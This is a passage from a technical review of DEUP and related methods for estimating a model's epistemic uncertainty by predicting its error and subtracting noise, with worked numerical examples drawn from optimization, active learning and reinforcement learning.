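The closest match comes from nuclear engineering. *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026) deals with networks that predict cross sections, which measure how likely neutrons are to interact with a material. The training outcomes come from a simulation based on random sampling, so they contain statistical noise. The expected squared residual is again the noise variance, σ², plus the excess risk, δ², where δ is the frozen network's error. For each of five frozen networks, the researchers train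 two more, one to predict δ and one to predict σ. The first predicts the model error directly, whereas DEUP obtains it by subtraction.

Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, propose a module called IO-CUE for networks that predict quantities. Its inputs are x and the frozen network's prediction f(x), and its output is a variance g. Training minimises the average of

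(y − f(x))² / (2g) + ½ ln g

At a given input, this average is lowest when g equals the expected squared error. For the model that predicts 5 when the true mean is 3 and the noise variance is 4, the best g is 8. IO-CUE therefore estimates the whole pointwise risk, as DEUP's error predictor does before the subtraction. The formula can also avoid the problem with log targets, because it scales each squared error relative to g, but the best g is still the ordinary mean of the squared errors.

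Bramlage and Curio also differ from DEUP in their choice of data. In their main experiment, a network estimates distances in photographs of rooms, and IO-CUE learns from 10% of the images on which that network trained, so the losses are in-sample. IO-CUE still did well on ordinary test images, where the rank correlation between score and error was 0.53, compared with 0.40 for an ensemble of five networks. But it underestimated the errors on mirrored images. It was also worse than the ensemble at separating mirrored from ordinary images. Its AUROC, the probability that a random mirrored image gets a higher score than a random ordinary one, was 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the ensemble.

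Performance improved markedly after Bramlage and Curio blurred and recoloured some of the images used to train the module. The frozen network had not trained on these altered images, so its errors on them were closer to out-of-sample errors. They also found that the module needs to be about as complex as the frozen network to recover its errors reliably, so the method still takes considerable compute even though the original network is not retrained.

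Xu and Fan (2026) introduce CUPID, a module that works inside the frozen network. It takes the internal features at one layer, alters them, and passes the result through the remaining layers to get a second output. Training rewards the module for changing the features as much as possible while changing the output as little as possible. The change in the output that remains despite this training is the score for epistemic uncertainty. They argue that the score will be large where the output is sensitive to the features or where an unfamiliar input leads to an unusually large alteration.

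This part of the training objective does not use the true outcome, so the score does not estimate excess risk. For example, if a frozen network outputs 5 for every input, no change to its features can change its output. CUPID's epistemic score is therefore zero, even at an input where the true mean is 3 and the excess risk is 4.

CUPID's score for aleatoric uncertainty does depend on observed errors. The module fits a variance to the squared difference between the true outcome and the second output, using the frozen network's training data. If the second output stays close to the first, the best variance for the network that outputs 5 is again 8, the sum of noise and excess risk. The score Xu and Fan call aleatoric is therefore closer to the target of DEUP's error predictor, except that it is fitted to in-sample losses.

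On a set of eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, Xu and Fan's aleatoric score separated the network's mistakes from its correct answers better than their epistemic score did, with an AUROC of 0.870 against 0.769. They infer that noise is the main source of uncertainty in that set, and they report that its images are noisier than those in a set of skin photographs, where the epistemic score did better. But the aleatoric score is fitted to squared errors, which include excess risk, so it could predict mistakes well even without much noise in the data. It did worse than chance at separating glaucoma photographs from a different collection from the familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.379, while the epistemic score reached 0.877.

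## How is the noise estimated, and what if the estimate is wrong?

DEUP subtracts a noise estimate, a(x), from the predicted loss, so any error in a(x) carries over to the DEUP score. Lahlou and colleagues estimate a(x) in different ways, depending on what the learner can find out about the outcomes.

If the learner knows that outcomes are deterministic, as in the optimization tasks, the noise is zero and the predicted loss estimates the excess risk. In other settings, the learner can estimate the noise by requesting several outcomes at the same input and measuring how much they vary. If neither is possible, Lahlou and colleagues set the noise estimate a(x) to zero and use the predicted loss as a pessimistic substitute for the excess risk. Because noise is never negative, the risk is an upper bound on the excess risk, and so is the predicted loss if the error predictor is accurate. Outside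 knowledge can also supply a(x), such as the stated margin of error of a laboratory instrument.

### Repeated measurements at one input

Under squared loss, the noise at x is the variance of the outcome there. Given K independent outcomes at x, Lahlou and colleagues multiply their empirical variance by K/(K − 1), then train a model to predict the result from x. The factor is needed because outcomes lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. With two outcomes, the formula becomes half the squared difference:

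½(y₁ − y₂)²

This holds because each outcome is the true mean plus an independent noise term, y₁ = μ + ε₁ and y₂ = μ + ε₂, so the mean cancels in the difference and leaves ε₁ − ε₂. When this is squared, the cross term averages to zero and the rest averages to σ² + σ², so half the squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the noise variance σ². The formula doesn't use the main predictor, so the predictor's mistakes cannot distort the noise estimate.

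A single pair still gives an imprecise estimate of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², half the squared difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ². Using five outcomes at the same input would halve that standard deviation. Lahlou and colleagues instead pool pairs from many inputs by fitting a model to them, but this model can be misspecified too. If it fits a straight line when the noise peaks in the middle of the input range, it will underestimate the noise there.

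Lahlou and colleagues try the method on a toy problem much like the earlier Gaussian process example with a gap in its data, but with Gaussian noise added to the outcomes. To estimate the noise, they draw a second outcome at each training input and fit a model to half the squared differences, using linear regression to avoid overfitting. A second Gaussian process learns the total error of the first from extra out-of-sample data in sparsely covered regions. Subtracting the noise estimate from this total gives the DEUP score. The band given by the first process's own standard deviation misses the true function in more places than it did without noise. But some of the DEUP scores are negative, which is impossible for an excess risk. Lahlou and colleagues explain that nothing in the training prevents negative scores, and they advise clipping them, either at zero or with a smooth curve.

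Clipping the score at zero biases it upwards. If the true excess risk is zero and the score has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the raw score averages zero but the clipped score averages about 0.2. Clipping also gives every negative score the same rank. A smooth curve keeps the order but still raises low scores. It may be more useful to look at the negative scores before removing them, because a large cluster of them in one region suggests that the noise estimate is too high there or the predicted loss is too low.

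This toy problem is the only experiment in the paper that subtracts a noise estimate. For the drug combinations, Lahlou and colleagues note that repeated experiments would make the subtraction possible, but they evaluate the total predicted error. For the photographs, they ignore the noise from inconsistent human labels, saying that measuring it would take a human study. Peterson and colleagues had published such a study in 2019. Their CIFAR-10H data set has labels from at least 50 people for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The paper's main results therefore test the error predictor but hardly test the subtraction.

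### Leaving the noise out

If a(x) is too high, the score is too low by the same amount, and vice versa. An error that is the same at every input shifts all the scores equally, so it can change which inputs pass a fixed threshold but not how they rank. An error that varies between inputs can also change the ranking.

Suppose the noise is 9 at input A and 1 at input B, while the excess risk (the squared gap between the main predictor's output and the true mean) is 1 at A and 4 at B. The total expected loss is then 10 at A and 5 at B, so a learner that uses total loss will select A for labeling, even though the main predictor has more to learn at B. Selection by reducible holdout loss, a rule for choosing training examples, subtracts another model's loss to avoid this mistake.

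Lahlou and colleagues recommend the substitute mainly for ranking, and only where there is no reason to suspect that the noise varies much between inputs. They add that people make the same assumption whenever they use the total variance or entropy of a Bayesian forecast to measure epistemic uncertainty. The substitute is safer for deciding whether to rely on a prediction. A user who rejects predictions with a high total loss will reject some that no model could improve, but skipping the subtraction will not lead them to accept a bad one.

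Subtracting a correct noise estimate a(x) can still reverse a ranking if the error predictor gives the same prediction for inputs with different risks. DEUP's error predictor often receives only the density and variance at x, while the procedure for growing data sets subtracts the noise at x itself. Suppose two equally common kinds of input have the same density and variance. One has noise 9 and squared bias 4, and the other has noise 1 and squared bias 1. Their risks are 13 and 2, so the error predictor learns to predict 7.5 for both. Subtracting the correct noise gives −1.5 for the first kind and 6.5 for the second, although the first has the larger excess risk. Subtracting the average noise of 5 gives 2.5 for both, which is their correct average excess risk. The noise estimate should therefore not distinguish between inputs that have the same predicted loss because the error predictor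 receives the same features for them.

### The cost of subtracting

The subtraction is most useful where there is a lot of noise, but it is also least precise there. At input A, a single squared error is (b + ε)², where b is the bias and ε is the noise term. Expanding it gives b² + 2bε + ε². For Gaussian noise, the last two terms are uncorrelated and have variances of 4σ²b² and 2σ⁴. With σ² = 9 and b² = 1, the total is

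2(81) + 4(9)(1) = 198

The standard deviation is therefore about 14, while the excess risk is only 1. To reduce the standard error to 0.5, the error predictor has to average about 790 comparable errors, even with the exact noise value. At input B the variance is only 18, so 72 errors are enough.

A small relative error in the predicted loss also has a large effect at A. If the error predictor is 10% too high and outputs 11 instead of 10, the score doubles from 1 to 2. If it is 10% too low, the score falls to zero. An error predictor can therefore predict loss very accurately and still be nearly useless for estimating excess risk.

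The noise estimate need not add to this cost if both outcomes of a pair are out-of-sample. Let e₁ and e₂ be the main predictor's errors on the two outcomes. The average of their squares minus half their squared difference is

½(e₁² + e₂²) − ½(e₁ − e₂)² = e₁e₂

so DEUP's subtraction reduces to multiplying the two errors. The noise terms are independent, and the product therefore averages to b², the excess risk. At input A its variance is 99, so about 396 pairs give a standard error of 0.5. That is again about 790 outcomes, the same number as when the noise is known exactly. The toy experiment doesn't have this advantage, because its repeats are at training inputs and its errors come from other data. With 792 errors at inputs like A and a noise estimate from 792 separate pairs, the standard error would be about 0.67.

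Collecting pairs also halves the number of inputs a learner can explore on a fixed budget, and a second label at an old input usually improves the main predictor less than a label at a new one.

### A classifier's own entropy

A probabilistic classifier's own forecast can provide a noise estimate. If the classifier gives the positive class a probability of p, and that probability is correct, the expected squared loss is p(1 − p). This self-entropy estimate, which also serves as a baseline for judging loss predictors, requires no extra data, but it depends on the forecast whose error DEUP is meant to measure.

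Suppose the classifier predicts 0.5 and the true probability is 0.9. Its squared loss is 0.25 whichever outcome occurs. The self-entropy estimate of the noise is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the estimated excess risk is zero. The true noise is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the true excess risk is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, call such a prediction a blind spot, because the loss is the same for both labels and the label can't be inferred from it.

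Away from 0.5 the difference is no longer always zero, but it still isn't the excess risk. If the true probability is q, the expected loss minus the self-entropy estimate is

(q − p)(1 − 2p)

while the excess risk is (q − p)². For a classifier that predicts 0.6 when the truth is 0.9, the difference is −0.06. For one that predicts 0.9 when the truth is 0.6, it is 0.24. The excess risk is 0.09 in both cases. The difference detects overconfidence and underconfidence, but DEUP needs a measure of distance from the truth.

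Calibrating the classifier doesn't help. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A classifier that can't distinguish them predicts 0.5 for every coin. It is perfectly calibrated, because half of all tosses land heads, and its expected loss equals its self-entropy estimate. But its excess risk is 0.16 on every coin.

### Learning the variance from single outcomes

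Researchers in reinforcement learning also need to subtract noise from prediction error when they build curiosity-driven agents. Such an agent predicts what it will observe next and receives a reward when its prediction is wrong, which draws it towards places it can't yet predict. The reward can also draw it to a television that shows static, which is known as the noisy TV problem, because no amount of experience makes static predictable.

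*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) trains one network to predict both the next observation and the variance of that prediction. It fits both outputs with a Gaussian likelihood, adding a weight λ on the term that keeps the variance from growing. The agent's reward is the squared prediction error minus η times the predicted variance, averaged over the parts of the observation. The method needs only one outcome per input and no separate noise model.

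The first test uses pairs of images of handwritten digits. The network has to predict the same image again after a 0, and a random digit from 2 to 9 after a 1. A network that uses plain squared error keeps giving much larger rewards to the random pairs, while the new method comes to reward both kinds equally. The second test places agents in small grid worlds with four or six rooms, where one of the agent's actions can trigger a noisy TV. An agent that uses the new method explores about as well as an ordinary curious agent when there is no TV, and is the only one to explore much of the world when there is one.

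But the learned variance includes excess risk as well as noise because, as with IO-CUE, the best variance matches the whole expected squared error, here divided by λ. If λ and η are both 1, as in the digit experiment, the reward therefore approaches zero even where the excess risk is large. The reward is large only while the variance output lags behind the errors, as in places the agent has rarely visited.

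This may be acceptable for exploration. Mavor-Parker and colleagues want their agent to pursue errors due to limited data, and an error that the network can never learn to remove would trap the agent just as static does. But DEUP's estimate is meant to include error from misspecification, so the same behaviour defeats its purpose. Subtracting a learned variance gives the excess risk only if the mean is already close to the truth wherever the variance is fitted. The digit experiment doesn't test this assumption, because an ideal method should eventually give both kinds of pair an equally small reward.

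Older statistical methods that estimate noise from a fitted model's residuals depend on the same assumption. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) adapts two of them to deep networks. One assumes equal noise everywhere and gives high values far from the training data, while the other uses the size of individual residuals and gives high values where outcomes are noisy. Comparing the two can show whether a prediction is uncertain because of sparse data or noise, and requires only one trained network. But Nodet and George estimate only the variance of the predictions, because the bias depends on the unknown Bayes predictor. If the model is too simple, its residuals also contain bias, which then looks like noise.

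### Predicting pairs of outcomes

If each coin is tossed only once, the bag of biased coins produces the same data as a bag of fair coins, half heads and half tails. Tossing each coin twice makes the bags easy to distinguish, because fair coins give two different results half the time and the biased coins do so only 18% of the time. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites a general result by Barber (2020) that, without assumptions about the true process, single outcomes can't show how close a model's probabilities are to the truth.

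Johnson and colleagues therefore train a model on pairs of outcomes and let it see one outcome while it predicts the other. They compare this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. A student who already knows the subject gains nothing from peeking. In the same way, seeing one toss of a coin that is known to be fair doesn't change the forecast for the next. For an outcome y, they turn the size of the change into an estimate of the squared error:

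V(y) = p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)]

For the biased coins, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5. After one head, the coin is probably one of those biased towards heads, and the probability of another head rises to 0.82. The estimate is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the excess risk that self-entropy missed. For fair coins, the probability stays at 0.5 and the estimate is zero.

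The estimate is correct on average if the model is calibrated on pairs, meaning that its predicted probabilities for each pair of outcomes match the observed frequencies among inputs with the same predictions. Unlike the Bayesian methods, this result doesn't require the true process to lie in the model's hypothesis space. Calibration also gives a loose guarantee for individual inputs. If the estimate is at most 0.0001 for a group of coins, then at least 95% of those coins have a true probability within about 0.045 of the prediction.

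Johnson and colleagues test this on CIFAR-10H by training networks on two random human labels per image. Their better version predicts an average squared error of 0.054, summed over the ten classes, and its actual error is 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks predicts 0.014, but its actual error is 0.053. When the task is made harder by adding extra classes and scrambling the centre of each image, the ensemble's actual error rises to 0.148, but its predicted error stays at 0.014. The pair method predicts 0.153, and its actual error is 0.150. This is good evidence that pairs of labels can reveal errors shared by an ensemble's members, at least on images similar to the training set.

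Some of the networks overfitted the small data set and produced negative variance estimates, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty for negative values. For outcomes with two classes, they also describe a correction that works even if the model is badly calibrated. For each held-out pair of outcomes (a million pairs in their demonstration), they multiply the model's two errors and divide by the variance it predicted. If these ratios average more than 1, the predicted variances are too small and need scaling up.

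DEUP's replicate estimator would also have worked on the coins. With outcomes coded as 0 and 1, half the squared difference is ½ when the two tosses differ and 0 when they match. For the biased coins this averages 0.09, and subtracting it from the loss of 0.25 leaves 0.16. The pair method has the advantage of training one model to learn both the forecast and its error, rather than fitting a separate regression for each. It also extends to text, where the many correct ways to word an answer count as noise.

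### More than two labels

Two labels are enough for squared loss because the noise, p(1 − p), is a quadratic function of the true probability p. For log loss, the noise is an entropy, which is not a polynomial in p. The expected value of any score computed from k labels is a polynomial in p of degree at most k, so no fixed number of labels gives an unbiased estimate of entropy at every input.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends pair prediction to k labels and shows how closely such estimates can approximate entropy as k grows. The paper gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. Every scan with that prediction may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to distinguish them. The paper's models separate these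 cases by outputting a mixture, a weighted set of possible label distributions. The mixture puts all its weight on 50% in the first case, and half on 0% and half on 100% in the second.

A model is higher-order calibrated if each mixture it outputs matches the actual mixture of label distributions among the inputs that receive it. The average entropy of the distributions in the mixture then equals the average true noise over those inputs. Ahdritz and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about how the labels arise, but the guarantee doesn't apply to single inputs. If a model gives the same output for ambiguous and clear scans, its noise estimate will be too low for the ambiguous ones and too high for the clear ones. This fits the rule that DEUP's noise estimate should be no more detailed than its predicted loss.

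An existing classifier can approximately satisfy the condition without retraining. In their image experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues train an ordinary network on single labels and sort images into 100 bins by the network's top class and confidence. For each bin, they collect the human label counts of its images and use these counts as the mixture for every future image in that bin. They use half of CIFAR-10H for this step and the other half for testing. More labels per image make the noise estimates more accurate, with a clear benefit beyond two.

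Ahdritz and colleagues give a formula for how many images are needed to get within 0.1 of the right mixture in one bin with 95% confidence. With two labels per image, it gives about 1,000 images for two classes and about 8,200 for ten. With 50 labels per image and ten classes, there are more than 12 billion possible label counts, and the formula gives an even larger number of images. The experiment had only 5,000 images across all its bins, and the results still improved with more labels, so the formula greatly overstates what is needed in practice. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to divide a budget between more labels per input and more inputs.

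The images with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty are mostly unusual but easy for people to identify, such as objects seen from odd angles. The images with the most noise are mostly blurred or ambiguous. One of them shows a cat in a person's arms, which doesn't look ambiguous, but the people who labelled it disagreed.

### What counts as a repeat

All the methods that use several outcomes need a process that can produce more than one for the same input. Crowdsourced labelling can do this, and so can a large model whose answers a smaller one is learning to imitate. Ahdritz and colleagues give health outcomes as a counterexample, since each occurs only once per patient. Two doctors can assess the same scan, but their disagreement measures the noise in doctors' opinions rather than in patients' outcomes. If both follow the same mistaken rule, they will agree on every scan,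 however unpredictable the patients' recoveries are.

Repeated measurements also have to differ in everything the input x leaves out. In the earlier example of the unrecorded switch, the noise is 4. An experimenter who measures twice while the switch stays in the same position gets the same outcome both times and estimates the noise as zero. DEUP would then count the model's whole risk of 8 as excess risk, which is twice the true figure. Two measurements of one biological sample on the same afternoon can have this problem, because they share the cell culture, the reagents and the temperature of the room.

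Recording an extra feature can lower the noise, and Nodet and George note that cleaning up the labels can too. Either change makes an old noise estimate out of date. If the experimenter starts to record the switch but the model ignores it, the model's whole risk of 8 becomes excess risk, but subtracting the old noise estimate of 4 would give an excess risk of only 4.

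## Does it help choose what to label or test next?

A learner that searches for the maximum of an expensive function has to weigh high predicted values against uncertainty. Lahlou and colleagues do this with a standard rule, expected improvement. It treats the unknown value at an input as a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. If the best value so far is b, a result above b counts as the amount by which it exceeds b, and any other result counts as zero. The average of these amounts is

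EI = (m − b) Φ(z) + s φ(z), where z = (m − b)/s

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The learner tests the input with the highest expected improvement.

Suppose the best value so far is 1.0. Candidate A has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so its expected improvement is about 0.0004. Candidate B has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its expected improvement is about 0.05, more than 100 times as high. If the learner wrongly estimates B's standard deviation as 0.05, B's expected improvement falls below 10⁻¹¹ and the learner picks A. It won't test B until that estimate exceeds about 0.13, so it never collects the result that would reveal the mistake.

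### Why the scale of the scores matters

Expected improvement depends on the size of the uncertainty scores as well as their order. Suppose a third candidate, C, is right next to the best point so far and has a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. With correct standard deviations, the learner prefers B to C. If it underestimates every standard deviation by the same factor, it may prefer C. A learner that keeps choosing candidates like C climbs the nearest peak and stays there.

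DEUP could introduce such an error when it converts its predicted squared error into the standard deviation that expected improvement needs, which requires taking a square root. In the 2021 version of the paper, Lahlou and colleagues treat the prediction as the variance of the Gaussian, which implies a square root. In the 2023 version, they treat it as the standard deviation, but they write in an appendix that they fit a Gaussian process's variance to the squared error, which again suggests a square root.

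The logarithmic targets in these experiments also shrink the scores, because the error predictor then estimates a geometric mean. If the errors are Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation is only 53% of the true value. The table gives the expected improvement of the three candidates under each treatment.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.01 |
| True standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
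| Expected improvement with the true deviation | 0.0004 | 0.052 | 0.011 |
| With a deviation learned from logarithms | below 0.0001 | 0.0075 | 0.010 |
| With the squared error used as the deviation | below 0.0001 | 0.0019 | 0.010 |

The order of the uncertainties is the same in all three cases, but the learner chooses B with the true deviations and C in the other two.

### Searching for a maximum

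Lahlou and colleagues first try DEUP on a one-dimensional function they designed to have many local maxima. Each run begins with six known points and adds up to 50 more. They compare DEUP with an ordinary Gaussian process, an ensemble of three networks and a network with Monte Carlo dropout, all using expected improvement. They also compare it with random choice.

Over five runs, DEUP was the only method that consistently found the global maximum within the budget. The Gaussian process tended to get stuck on local maxima and did worse than random choice. The ensemble and dropout did worst. Lahlou and colleagues attribute this to training on in-sample data, which keeps the two methods' uncertainty estimates from generalising to new inputs.

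In this comparison, DEUP differs from the ordinary Gaussian process both in predicting values with a neural network and in learning its uncertainty from errors. Pairing the same neural network with the Gaussian process's variance, used directly, would show how much the error predictor contributes. The paper's feature comparison tests only which inputs help the error predictor. Lahlou and colleagues ran the same search five times with each set of inputs and compared the best values found by the 40th step. Once the error predictor had the Gaussian process's variance, adding the density or the bit for training examples brought no further gain.

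They repeated the search with the same settings on Levi N.13, a standard two-dimensional test function shaped like a rippled hill. Its maximum is 0, at (1, 1), and its value at the corner (−10, −10) of the search area is −242. DEUP was again the only method that consistently reached the maximum in under 56 evaluations.

The ten-dimensional Ackley function provides a cleaner test. It has a single global maximum of 0 at the origin, surrounded by many lower peaks. Here DEUP starts from the same kind of model as the ordinary Gaussian process and only recalibrates its variance to estimate uncertainty. Each run began with 20 points. The ordinary process got stuck on local maxima, while DEUP consistently reached the global maximum over three runs.

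If the recalibration doesn't change how the variances rank, DEUP's advantage must come from the balance between uncertainty and predicted value, as in the choice between B and C. Multiplying the Gaussian process's standard deviations by a suitable constant might achieve much of the same gain, so this would be a useful control.

Lahlou and colleagues also use DEUP in TuRBO, a strong method for high-dimensional search that fits several local Gaussian processes rather than a single global one. DEUP recalibrates the variance of each local model. They ran TuRBO with and without DEUP on Ackley functions of several dimensions, allowing each version 120 function calls, including the 20 initial points. The version with DEUP found higher values throughout, and its lead was larger in higher dimensions. This comparison is more demanding than the others because plain TuRBO already handles many local maxima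 well.

All these results come from a small number of runs. If "consistently" means that all three runs succeeded on the ten-dimensional function, the true success rate could be as low as 37% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). For five successes in five runs, it could be as low as 55%. The optimization experiments took about one day of processor time in total, so doing many more runs would have been feasible.

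### What noise would change

All these functions are noiseless, so the experiments don't test DEUP's subtraction. The experiments used the optimization library BoTorch, whose documentation for a closely related rule, probability of improvement, describes the best value so far as "assumed noiseless".

When outcomes are noisy, subtracting the noise from the predicted error could affect which input the learner tests. Suppose an input has a true mean of 0.7, which the main predictor already knows exactly, and its outcomes vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.4. The expected squared error is 0.16, all of it from noise. Without the subtraction, the learner gives this input the same expected improvement as candidate B, about 0.05, even though no number of tests will show that its true mean exceeds 1.0. The errors never shrink, so the learner may keep testing this input. Subtracting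 the correct noise leaves an uncertainty of zero, which reduces the expected improvement to zero.

Noise also makes the best value so far, b, unreliable. If a lucky measurement sets b to 1.0 when the true mean at that input is 0.8, a candidate with a true mean of 0.9 looks worse than the current best, although it is better. DEUP's noise estimate doesn't correct this, because the error is in b. The learner could set b to the predicted mean at the best input rather than to the highest observed outcome.

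### A laboratory search for drug pairs

*RECOVER* (Bertin, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2022), which shares four authors with DEUP, describes a platform that chooses which pairs of existing drugs to test against cancer cells in real, noisy experiments. A neural network predicts how strongly two drugs reinforce each other. If one drug alone leaves 80% of cells alive and the other leaves 50%, the pair would leave 40% if their effects were independent. If the pair leaves only 25%, its synergy score is the difference, 0.15 or 15 points.

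The platform selects pairs by their upper confidence bound, a score that rises with both the predicted synergy and its uncertainty. Bertin and colleagues define this uncertainty as the standard deviation of the platform's predictive distribution, and their definition doesn't mention DEUP. Their results therefore aren't evidence for DEUP, but they are an example of a working uncertainty-guided search.

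A simulation with a budget of 300 tests used models trained on one published drug study and revealed results from another. Choosing all 300 drug pairs in advance with RECOVER was only slightly better than choosing at random. Most of the improvement came from testing in batches of 30 and retraining after each batch. This loop needed roughly a fifth to a tenth as many experiments as random choice to find highly synergistic pairs. An older network, DeepSynergy, did almost as well with the same loop, so much of the gain may come from retraining on fresh results, regardless of how good the uncertainty estimate is.

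Bertin and colleagues tested drug pairs on a line of breast cancer cells. A calibration round included 20 random pairs and 10 chosen by models. In the next round, each of the 30 pairs had to include a drug not yet used in the experiments, because the model predicted poorly for unfamiliar drugs. In three further rounds, the platform could choose any pairs as long as no drug appeared more than five times. After only three rounds, including calibration, highly synergistic pairs had become more common among those selected. The whole search tested about 5% of the possible pairs, and some of the pairs it found were already under study in clinical trials. But part of the exploration came from the rule about new drugs, which requires no uncertainty estimate.

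### Exploration in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, and it has to try unfamiliar actions to find better ones. Lahlou and colleagues test DEUP on CartPole, a simple task of pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They start from a deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the total future reward, Q(s, a), of taking action a in state s.

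The agent never observes this total directly. After each action, it builds a target from the reward it received plus γ times its own highest prediction for the next state, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. The difference between target and prediction is the temporal-difference error. DEUP's error predictor, E, learns the square of this error for each action. Its only input is the logarithm of a density d(s), which is high for states like those the agent has recently visited. After a warm-up period, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

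Q(s, a) + κ E(log d(s))(a)

where κ sets the weight of the bonus. It also takes a random action with a small probability.

Lahlou and colleagues compare this agent with three others: a DQN that explores only through random actions, one that uses dropout, and Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value predictors. Over five runs, the DEUP agent reached low regret (the reward lost compared with ideal behaviour) faster than all three. They call the experiment a proof of concept and leave more complex environments to future work.

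The temporal-difference error is an imperfect measure of how wrong Q is, because the target contains the network's own predictions. If every prediction is too high by 10 and γ is 0.99, the target is too high by 9.9. In a deterministic task, the temporal-difference error is then −0.1 and its square is 0.01, although the true squared error of the prediction is 100. The error predictor can therefore almost entirely miss mistakes that neighbouring states share. Lahlou and colleagues point out that targets keep moving during training, so even old experiences act somewhat like out-of-sample data. This helps with memorised outcomes but doesn't remove errors that the prediction and target share.

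The bonus also has no noise term, so random rewards would increase it. Because density is the only feature, the agent partly resembles older agents that receive a bonus just for visiting rare states. Comparing it with a plain density bonus would show what the learned errors add.

In later work on exploration, Lahlou used a different measure of uncertainty. In *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, Muhammad and Lahlou (2025) study GFlowNets, networks that learn to build objects step by step and produce high-reward objects more often. They add a network that predicts several unknown outcomes jointly, which can capture correlations that DEUP's separate scores leave out. Muhammad and Lahlou consider joint predictions especially important for decisions made in sequence.

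### Choosing which examples to label

Lahlou and colleagues don't test DEUP on a standard pool-based active-learning benchmark. In such a benchmark, the learner requests labels in batches from a large pool of unlabelled examples and retrains after each batch. Researchers then compare the accuracy that different selection rules achieve with the same number of labels. Optimization differs because the learner only needs to be accurate near the maximum.

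The active-learning method closest to DEUP is the loss-prediction module in *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019). Yoo and Kweon attach a small module to the main network and train the two together, so that the module learns to predict the main network's loss on each training example. The module then predicts losses for the unlabelled pool, and people label the examples with the highest predicted losses.

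Yoo and Kweon first trained the module to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual loss, as DEUP does, but active learning with that module did worse than earlier methods. The overall size of the losses changes while the main network trains, so the scale of the module's targets kept changing. They instead train it on pairs of examples to predict which of the two has the larger loss. *Learning to Rank for Active Learning* (2020) extends this from pairs to whole lists of examples but keeps the same selection rule.

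The failure does not necessarily apply to DEUP, because DEUP fits its error predictor after the main predictor has finished training. But the scale of the errors in DEUP's error dataset can also change as the main predictor changes, and the dataset-dependent features have to account for that.

Training the module only to rank losses avoids the problem, but the resulting scores have no fixed unit, so noise can't be subtracted from them. An active learner that uses these scores will therefore favour noisy examples too. The scores also can't be used to calculate expected improvement.

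### Subtracting another model's loss

Mindermann and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, remove noise by comparing two models on the same outcome. Their score, the reducible holdout loss, is

loss of the current model on (x, y) − loss of a holdout model on (x, y)

The score is the current model's loss on an example minus the loss of a holdout model trained on separate data. If an image has the wrong label, both models will probably have a large loss on it, so the score is small. If the current model has already learned an example, its loss is small, so the score is small or negative. The score is high when the current model gets an example wrong that the holdout model gets right.

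Calculating reducible holdout loss requires the label y, so it can save training time by choosing among labelled examples, but it can't help decide which examples to label. DEUP and Yoo and Kweon's module can help with that decision because they predict a loss before anyone has labelled the example. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2021), an earlier workshop version, describes the procedure for reducible holdout loss. A small model trained on the holdout data scores every training example once. At each training step, the learner draws a large random batch, computes the current loss on each example, subtracts the stored score, and trains only on the examples with the largest differences. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where the agent chooses which stored experiences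 to learn from again.

For a Bayesian learner and log loss, if the comparison model has learned from both the current training data and the holdout set, the score exactly equals the amount by which training on the example would reduce the loss on the holdout set. Suppose the holdout set contains one toss of a coin from the earlier bag of biased coins, and it landed heads. The current model gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.693 nats. A model that has also seen the holdout toss gives another head a probability of 0.82, so its loss is 0.198. If the training example is another toss of the same coin that landed heads, its score is the difference, 0.495. Training on that example would raise the current model's probability for the holdout toss from 0.5 to 0.82, which reduces the holdout loss by the same 0.495.

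A training example that landed tails scores about −1.02, because learning from it would lower the probability the model gives to the holdout toss. In practice, Mindermann and colleagues train the comparison model on the holdout data alone, which takes much less compute but makes the equality approximate.

This quantity is close to the expected fall in error over all inputs, which Paplhám and colleagues recommend using for active learning instead of excess risk.

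The holdout score is also related to excess risk. Averaged over the outcomes at x, each model's loss is its excess risk plus the same noise, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels the noise and leaves the difference between the two excess risks. In the earlier example, the true mean is 3, the noise variance is 4 and the main predictor outputs 5. If the holdout model outputs 3.5, the average difference in squared loss is 8 − 4.25 = 3.75, close to the main predictor's true excess risk of 4. Single differences also vary less than single losses, with a standard deviation of 6 instead of 9.8.

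An error predictor could in principle learn from such differences, without a separate noise estimate, and then score unlabelled inputs. But it would miss every error the two models share, such as the bias of two straight lines fitted to x². DEUP aims to include such bias in its estimate.

### Learning progress

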